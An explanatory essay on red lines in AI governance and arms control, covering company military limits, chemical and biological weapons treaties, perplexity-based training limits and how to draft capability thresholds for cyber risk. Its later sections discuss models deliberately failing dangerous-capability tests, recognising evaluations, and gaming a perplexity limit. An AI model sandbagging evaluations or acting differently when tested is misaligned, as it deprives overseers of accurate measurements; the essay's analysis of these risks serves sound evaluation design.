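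On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue training, before a model is released. OpenAI called the most rigorous version of these documents an aspiration.

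### Two limits on military use

Another kind of red line limits what customers may do with a model, however capable it is. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it did not intend to do either, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do.

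In late February 2026, the week it published version 3 of its policy, Anthropic refused to give way. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which discourages military contractors from dealing with it. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI released Astra.

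Within days, Anthropic gave up one red line and kept two others. If it had kept its promise to pause, it could have lost its place among the leading developers, and its staff could rarely be certain whether a model had met the condition for pausing. By keeping its military limits, it lost a customer and faced a great deal of legal trouble, but it could go on building better models. It also did not need to measure a model's abilities to know that the Pentagon was asking it to delete two prohibitions. Refusing may have helped it keep staff and customers who cared about those limits, so conscience may not be the whole explanation.

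The wording still leaves room for officials and engineers to disagree about how much data collection amounts to "mass" surveillance, or how much a human must do before a weapon stops being fully autonomous. A supplier may also have few ways to check how an army uses its model on secret networks. The episode shows most clearly that a company will sometimes accept heavy losses to keep a named prohibition in its contract. But the company could not control whether the military would get the same service elsewhere. Within hours of the government's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar principles, but it allowed the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes.

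## Limits competitors must share: arms control and AI proposals

A company that accepts a limit its competitors don't can lose business to them, while the customer still gets a similar service, as OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon shows. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. States that tried to limit their weapons had the same problem, with higher stakes and no court to enforce an agreement.

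A shared limit can survive without a court if each party expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Suppose a breach brings a gain *G*, and the other parties' response would cost the cheat *L*. If *q* is the probability that they recognise the breach and respond, the party does better to comply when

*q* × *L* > *G*.

Clear wording can raise *q*, because it helps the others decide whether they have seen a breach at all. Imagine a state that thinks there is a one in ten chance that its rival is cheating this year. Under a vague limit, something suspicious turns up in 60 percent of the years when a rival cheats, but also in 30 percent of the years when it complies. The probability that a suspicious-looking rival is really cheating is then

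(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.18.

A state that retaliated after every accusation would usually wreck the agreement over a false one, so it will probably hesitate, and its rival knows that. If a clear limit with good inspections instead exposes 90 percent of cheats and wrongly accuses an honest rival only 2 percent of the time, the same calculation gives an 83 percent chance that an accused rival has cheated, and the threat to retaliate becomes believable.

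### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how rivals can settle on a limit without discussing it. He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York without communicating beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. People choose it because they expect the other person to choose it too.

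Enemies in a war also have to guess which limits the other side will respect. Schelling's example was poison gas. "No gas" needs no further explanation, while "some gas" leaves each side guessing how much the other thinks is allowed, where and against whom. Two armies might in principle agree to use gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, and some of these rules might be fairer than a complete ban. But a complete ban gives both sides an obvious place to stop, whereas an army that has exceeded a quota by a little can easily exceed it by a little more.

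Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas in the Second World War and did not use it against one another's forces. That fits Schelling's argument, but fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, was just as clear in those cases. Gas was also less useful against armies with masks, so the great powers lost relatively little by not using it.

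A limit of zero is also easier to inspect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. An inspector who found one such missile had found a violation and did not need to count the rest. The weak point was the definition of a banned missile, which depended on its range. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile that could fly well beyond 500 kilometres, Russia said its range was 480 kilometres, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

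### Which laws of war armies obey

The political scientist James Morrow tested these ideas on a much larger set of cases in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He and Hyeran Jo had collected evidence on how states behaved in twentieth-century wars with each other, covering nine areas of law that included chemical and biological weapons, prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and conduct at sea. They graded each side's compliance towards each opponent on a four-step scale from full to none. They also recorded how clearly an act broke the law and whether the state or individual soldiers had chosen it.

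States complied best with rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with rules on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this to noise, meaning breaches that the state did not order. A frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner against orders, and the enemy cannot easily tell this from a policy of killing prisoners. A gas attack takes special shells, trained troops and a decision by senior commanders, so the victim has little reason to think it was unauthorised. A bright line makes reciprocity possible because each side can recognise the other's deliberate breaches and respond.

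The enemy's behaviour was one of the strongest predictors of how a state behaved. The link was stronger where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, which suggests the treaty helped them agree on what counted as a breach. Ratification by one side alone mattered mainly for democracies. Morrow thought a public legal promise constrains leaders who answer to voters, while dictators can more easily ratify a treaty and ignore it.

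These results do not fully isolate the effect of clarity. Two armies in the same war may both behave badly because the war is bitter, not because one is copying the other. States also tend to ratify treaties they already expect to obey. And some areas of law are harder to obey than others, since an army can usually fight without gas but may find it hard to besiege a city without harming civilians. In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found no evidence that states bound by the treaties on civilians killed fewer civilians deliberately. Morrow's account would predict the weakest effect in this area.

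The research on individual soldiers found that comrades and commanders influence what a soldier does. Morrow's evidence is about whether a government will keep ordering its soldiers to comply after its enemy seems to have stopped complying.

### Two treaties against poison and disease

After the Geneva Protocol, governments banned the weapons themselves in two treaties that differ in the respects relevant to this question.

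| Feature | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Ban | Germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification | Toxic chemicals, unless the purpose is a permitted one and the type and quantity fit it |
| Lists and numbers | None | Three lists of chemicals, each with its own limits; a state may hold at most one tonne in total of those on the strictest list |
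| Checking | No inspectorate; a state can complain to the UN Security Council | Compulsory declarations, routine inspections and inspections on demand |

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the biological weapons treaty, and it broke the treaty on an enormous scale. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to develop biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, but this one-sided limit did not restrain its rival. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could show them otherwise.

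In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but others, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, at first found the Soviet account plausible. Meselson and colleagues could visit and map the cases only after President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Settling whether the outbreak came from bad meat or a forbidden programme took 13 years, close to the worst case in the calculation above.

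The chemical treaty has a better record. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. But chemical weapons are easier to police. An army needs tonnes of a nerve agent and factories to make it, while a dangerous microbe can grow from a few cells in equipment that also makes vaccines. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when Moscow was more willing to admit inspectors. Better wording therefore explains only part of the treaty's success.

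The lists also had gaps. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The treaty's lists did not include that family of chemicals until its members added them the following year. The attack was still illegal, because the treaty's general ban covers any toxic chemical meant as a weapon, including those nobody has invented yet. The drafters combined this broad ban with precise lists that inspectors use to decide where to look. This combination worked better than the mix of specific and general rules that Mulder and colleagues tested in their experiments, perhaps because each part of the treaty serves a different purpose.

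### Obama's red line in Syria

In August 2012, President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government, which was fighting a civil war, that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line for the United States and change his "calculus". This defined the prohibited act fairly clearly, although "a whole bunch" might not cover a small attack. Obama did not specify how the United States would respond.

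Syria seems to have tested how much use of chemical weapons it could get away with. By June 2013 American intelligence had concluded that the government had used small amounts several times, killing 100 to 150 people. Obama promised more support for the rebels. On 21 August rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, but other estimates were in the hundreds.

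Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and he asked Congress for approval. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014.

Critics say the red line failed because it did not prevent the chemical attack on Ghouta, and the United States did not carry out the threatened punishment when Syria crossed it. Some argue that this encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later, but that is hard to establish. Daryl Press, a political scientist who studied earlier crises, found that leaders judge a threat mainly by the other side's current strength and interests, and much less by whether it kept its word last time.

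Obama defended the outcome. Air strikes could not have safely destroyed Syria's chemical weapons stocks, and the agreement removed 1,300 tonnes without military action. Syria had barely admitted to having these weapons before, and it gave them up while American ships were in position to attack, so the threat very probably helped.

Later attacks make this success look smaller. Chlorine attacks began in 2014. The treaty does not list chlorine because it has so many ordinary uses, but using it as a weapon is illegal. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, so it must have hidden some of its sarin or made more. The United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at an air base, and struck again with Britain and France after an attack in Douma a year later.

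The red line over Syria's chemical weapons mostly failed to stop chemical attacks, but it did better at removing the stockpile than almost anyone had expected. Inspectors could verify the destruction of what Syria had declared, but they could not be sure that it had declared everything. An AI developer that reports its own test results to its competitors would leave them in a similar position.

### Declarations on AI

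Governments and companies have signed several international texts on AI that use the language of arms control. Three of them differ mainly in who is supposed to set the limits.

| Text | Limit | Checking and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk | Companies publish their frameworks; no penalty |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Asks for "robust enforcement mechanisms" without designing them |
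| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | No common risk limits | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents |

Sixteen companies, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones, initially signed the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company decides what this promise means, even though the wording sounds absolute. In February 2026, Anthropic made its own promise to delay depend on its rivals, and the other signatories had no agreed way to decide whether this broke the Seoul commitments.

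The companies had also promised to publish their frameworks by a summit in France in February 2025, a deadline anyone could check. METR's survey counted twelve frameworks by December 2025, so many signatories published late or not at all, but several companies wrote their first framework in the weeks around the deadline. Here too, the definite part of the promise seems to have had the most visible effect.

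More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, backed the Global Call when its organisers launched it during the UN General Assembly. They suggested possible red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human control, but left the choice to governments, so the call itself sets no red line. Its only number is the deadline, and by early December 2026 no agreement was close.

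The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris text, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even full compliance would leave out two of the largest developers. A signatory that skips outside testing can claim that the testing was not appropriate. The promise to share alerts may prove more useful, because companies that learn of one another's accidents can more easily tell an accident from recklessness.

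### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Two weeks after the Paris Call, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which competitors could measure, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Testers can then give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens,

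log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower score means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent and the third model 47 percent.

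Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not settle what the limit or the milestone should be, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not say where the first limit should be.

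It could matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and have fallen by 0.156 a year since then. A developer would need almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

The measure is attractive because it gives a number where the companies' own frameworks use words like "meaningful" and "significant", and because it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which ability will be dangerous. But the number isn't tied to any particular danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

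### Whether two companies' scores mean the same thing

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered by publishing his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called the measure an excellent research tool but said it had drawbacks as a basis for a limit, including that each company measures it on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that people can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

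One problem with a limit on loss per token is that models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. The first divides the text into 1,300 tokens and scores 1,040 / 1,300 = 0.80. The second divides it into 1,950 tokens and scores 0.53. A lower limit of 0.70 would stop the second and permit the first, though neither predicts better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would have been much closer to an unadjusted limit. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. The adjustment is indeed easy, since testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. But competitors will scrutinise any measure that happens to favour the company proposing it.

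The choice of test text is harder to correct for. OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code, which rivals cannot access, and some kinds of text are more predictable than others. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought that a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a common test set. If so, the measure needs an equivalent of the OPCW, but this objection does not rule it out.

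The more serious drawback is that perplexity does not reflect the reinforcement learning companies use after pretraining to teach a model to reason, write code and act as an assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all the progress of those years.

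A limit on pretraining could push companies towards kinds of training it does not measure. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The financial officers who arranged leases at 89.9 percent responded similarly to a precise line.

A company near the limit could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones, and a change to its training method made for honest reasons could have the same effect. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

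Meanwhile, the companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that somebody could steal these methods, or that a company could use them to leap ahead when the limit ended. They still favour the proposal, provided that an independent body judges compliance, because a delay is worth having unless the later leap does more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer the proposal to restrict research on training methods too.

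Kaplan did not reject shared limits. He wrote that he was eager to work on common measures and that a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks. The two companies have at least begun to argue about which units to use, a step states usually had to take before they could limit a weapon.

### An essay without a figure and a wait of 14 days

Between these two technical posts, on 30 November, the heads of both companies published essays. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company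 should be willing to promise the same.

They endorsed perplexity as a measure but gave no figure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they also didn't say who would check compliance or how violations would be handled. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI had already given away valuable information about its models, a bigger sacrifice than most appeals involve. But a company could agree with everything in the essay and still train any model it liked.

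*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls for legislation with speed limits and announces first steps that Anthropic will take alone. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei explains that even this short delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

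The waiting period comes close to Schelling's "none", because no such research is permitted during those two weeks and one logged use would be a breach. Outsiders could not see a breach from a competitor's office, but embedded evaluators might. Amodei has begun to admit these independent experts, who have access like an employee's. The weaker terms are "advances the frontier" and the date on which training ends, both of which Anthropic would interpret. A company would lose so little by waiting that it could do so alone, but for the same reason the wait may not slow anyone down very much. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

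### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislation can bind competitors who would never sign a pledge, at least within one country. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) describes the bill's central power, a government order to block a dangerous model. Like SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Officials would also have to establish that the threat was "imminent" and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

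Because the definition concerns risk, the government could act before anyone died. This makes the threshold less exact than it looks, since officials would have to predict casualties instead of counting them, and the company could dispute whether an attack would hurt 40 people or 60. The threshold also applies to each incident separately, so a model that helped with 20 attacks, each killing five people, would contribute to 100 deaths without any attack reaching it.

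Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics by pointing out that the thresholds came from California law. In that law, SB 53, they determine which risks a company has to plan for, whereas in the draft bill they restrict when the government may step in. A threshold of fifty casualties may be sensible for requiring a plan but far too high for permitting an emergency order, particularly when officials must also prove that the danger is imminent. Mowshowitz, quoted by Novara Media, called the test an "absurdly high bar". Cimino conceded that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

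The draft would also prevent states from enforcing tougher safety laws. A common national rule would keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones, which is the main reason to want a shared limit. But if that rule is weak and states cannot set stricter ones, all competitors will share a limit that requires little of them.

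## Drafting and checking a capability threshold

Suppose an AI company's safety framework says only this about hacking: "We will act responsibly if a model poses serious cyber risk." To turn this into a limit that somebody could break, a drafter has to settle which harm to prevent, what to measure, where to set the threshold, what must happen and by when, who decides, what reason to give, which exceptions to allow and when to review the text.

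*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises experts to agree on thresholds while they design a test rather than debate them during the evaluation. A company that has already seen the test results knows which thresholds would delay its model.

### From a harm to a test

"Serious cyber risk" could mean anything from stolen passwords to a national blackout. The invented company in this example wants to prevent attacks that shut down hospitals, power grids or water supplies. It also has to say who the attacker is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises existing frameworks for not specifying whether they mean a model used by a novice or an expert. The company chooses a model that carries out a whole attack without human help, because this case is the easiest to test and such a model would be useful to novices and experts alike.

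The next step is to decide how much harm is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a risk threshold. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough to base a release decision on the estimate alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

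Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula for the first of these steps. The expected yearly harm from one kind of attack is

*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on essential services, 2 percent succeed and each success does 10 million dollars of damage, for a total of 200 million. If the company will accept no more than 500 million dollars of extra damage, its model must not raise the success rate by more than five percentage points, to 7 percent. Experts then judge which test score would correspond to a 7 percent success rate in the real world. Say they settle on 50 percent.

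That last judgement is the weakest part of the calculation. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for hacking as illustrative, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number. Wishful thinking could also bias the estimates, since a lower estimate of risk permits a higher threshold. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total.

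The test can follow the example of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and lets models attack them. The invented company uses 100 ranges, and a model succeeds on one if it takes control of the main servers. Building that many would be expensive, since AISI had only two in May 2026, but several companies could share the cost.

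The amount of computing a model may use and the version tested can change the result as much as the threshold does. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59 percent when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version tested in April. It also solved a second range that no earlier model had solved. A clause that specifies neither the computing limit nor the model version lets the company choose test conditions that favour it.

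### The number and its errors

Assume that the danger begins at a true success rate of 50 percent, and that the 100 tasks are independent, so that success on one says nothing about success on another. For a model with a true rate of 55 percent, the standard deviation of the score is

√(100 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5 points.

Chance alone will therefore often move a score by five points. The table gives the probability that a test score reaches each of two possible triggers.

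| True success rate | Score of 50 or more | Score of 40 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 18% | 87% |
| 35% | 0.1% | 17% |

With the trigger at 50, the test misses the 55 percent model about 13 percent of the time and wrongly flags the 45 percent model about 18 percent of the time. Lowering the trigger to 40 reduces the rate of misses to about 0.1 percent but raises the rate of false flags to about 87 percent.

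The better trigger depends on what each error costs. If the company is equally likely to be testing either of these two models, the lower trigger is better when a miss costs more than

(0.87 − 0.18) / (0.13 − 0.001) ≈ 5

times as much as a false alarm. A miss could contribute to a blackout and a false alarm would delay a product by some weeks, so this company chooses 40. Another company might weigh the two differently, and Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between them as a value judgement that no test can settle.

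With the trigger at 50, increasing the number of independent tasks to about 270 would reduce both errors to 5 percent each. But hard tasks are scarce. AISI's set of shorter hacking exercises contained only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

Tasks are also rarely independent. Suppose the 100 networks form 20 groups of five, and the five networks in each group run the same software and have results with a correlation of 0.5. The test then provides about as much information as 33 independent tasks. The chance of missing the 55 percent model rises from 13 to about 26 percent with the trigger at 50, and from 0.1 to about 4 percent with the trigger at 40. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns of a related mistake, counting repeated runs of the same task as new evidence.

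The usual formula for error bars makes small tests look more exact than they are. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known answers and found that, with 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the formula gives an error of zero, as though the model could never succeed. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, runs from zero to about 28 percent.

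This matters for a simpler trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a full attack on AISI's first range at all, because no model before 2026 had done so. This threshold is harder to dispute than one of 50 percent. They apply the rule only when the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero, so that it doesn't depend on one lucky run. But a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run can still trigger the rule. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would also escape the rule in about 60 percent of ten-attempt tests, because it would fail every attempt.

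### When to start building safeguards

A company that starts work on safeguards when a model reaches the trigger will finish too late. It needs an alert threshold, which it can calculate as

alert = limit − *g* × (*s* + *m*),

where *g* is the monthly rise in scores, *s* the number of months it takes to build the safeguards and *m* the number of months between tests. If scores rise 5 points a month, safeguards take four months and tests run monthly, the alert for a limit of 50 percent belongs at

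50 − 5 × (4 + 1) = 25 percent.

The extra month covers a model that scores just under the alert in one test and improves for another month before the next.

Because the invented company acts at 40 percent, it must lower the alert by the same ten points, to 15 percent. If the alert stayed at 25 percent, the company could still have two months of work left when a model reached the trigger. Even an alert at 15 percent can come late, because a model with a true rate of 15 percent scores below that in nearly half of tests. A month later, with a true rate of 20 percent, the model would score below 15 percent in only about 8 percent of tests.

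If scores rise faster, at 10 points a month, an alert at 25 comes too late. A model just under the alert will score about 35 in the next test and pass 50 six weeks after that, two and a half months before the safeguards are ready. The formula puts the alert at zero for a limit of 50 and below zero for a trigger of 40. Testing more often would hardly help, since scores rise 40 points in the four months it takes to build the safeguards. The company would have to build them before it saw any sign of the ability, or keep the model out of use until they were ready.

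AISI's estimates show how quickly such an assumption can go out of date. The institute measures hacking tasks by the time an expert would need, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat that trend too. If a company set its limit at a ten-hour task and needed five months' warning, it would set the alert at 6.5 hours under the first estimate and 4.8 hours under the second.

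Sometimes a capability jumps without an earlier trend in test scores. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An alert set at any score between zero and 100 percent on that range would have given no warning. Part of the jump probably comes from using a single network, which a model tends either to solve or not. Scores should rise more smoothly on a test with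 networks of graded difficulty.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company test more often or adjust its alerts if faster progress makes the safety margin look too thin. Google can also respond to an alert by updating the alert itself, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the real threshold. That is a sensible way to correct a badly chosen number, but a company could also use it to switch off an inconvenient warning. A drafter can prevent this by applying any looser number only to later models.

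### When the tests cannot settle the question

Many test results will be unclear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability, and that a model might do worse than anything testers find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

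A clause should apply when testers "cannot rule out" an ability, because otherwise a company could avoid its limit by testing badly. No test can prove that an ability is absent, so the drafter also has to define how much doubt counts. In this example, the drafter can use the 95 percent Wilson interval, which runs from about 31 to 50 percent for a score of 40 out of 100. The trigger of 40 is therefore roughly the point at which testers can no longer rule out a true rate of 50 percent.

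The rule will produce many false alarms. If the company tests four models a year with true rates of 45 percent, it will restrict three or four of them although none has reached the limit. People who defend computer systems would lose useful tools in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that companies must weigh such benefits to defenders, because many hacking skills are useful for both attack and defence. A framework should state this drawback openly, so that executives cannot later present it as an unforeseen reason to drop the rule.

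Error bars are also reliable only if the model is trying. A model that recognises a test might fail some tasks on purpose. Suppose a model can complete 55 percent of the tasks but deliberately fails a fifth of those. Its expected score drops to 44 percent, and its chance of scoring below a 40 percent trigger rises from 0.1 percent to about 18 percent. If it deliberately fails a third of them, it will usually score below the trigger, and adding more tasks will only narrow the error bars around a score that is too low.

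Models can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple detector trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two experiments. In one, altering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In the other, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers. Much of this research examines whether models behave well during tests, not whether they hide abilities, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether models fail tests deliberately.

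*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers made a model behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. Evaluators need access to a model's internals to do this, so the clause should guarantee that access.

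### The action, the decider and the exceptions

An action needs a deadline. In its May 2025 policy, since replaced, Anthropic said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put required safeguards in place immediately. "Promptly" could mean a day or three months. The invented clause allows 24 hours to restrict a model and four months to build the safeguards.

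Restricting access to selected customers is a common response, but the restriction may need to be very strict. Under Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figures, keeping the extra harm from a capable hacking model below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. The number of approved customers is therefore a poor measure of exposure unless somebody also checks how easily an attacker can pose as one.

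*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might also have the power to refuse permission. Under the invented clause, either of two people can impose the limit, but only a board committee can lift it, for the reasons illustrated by the Challenger launch.

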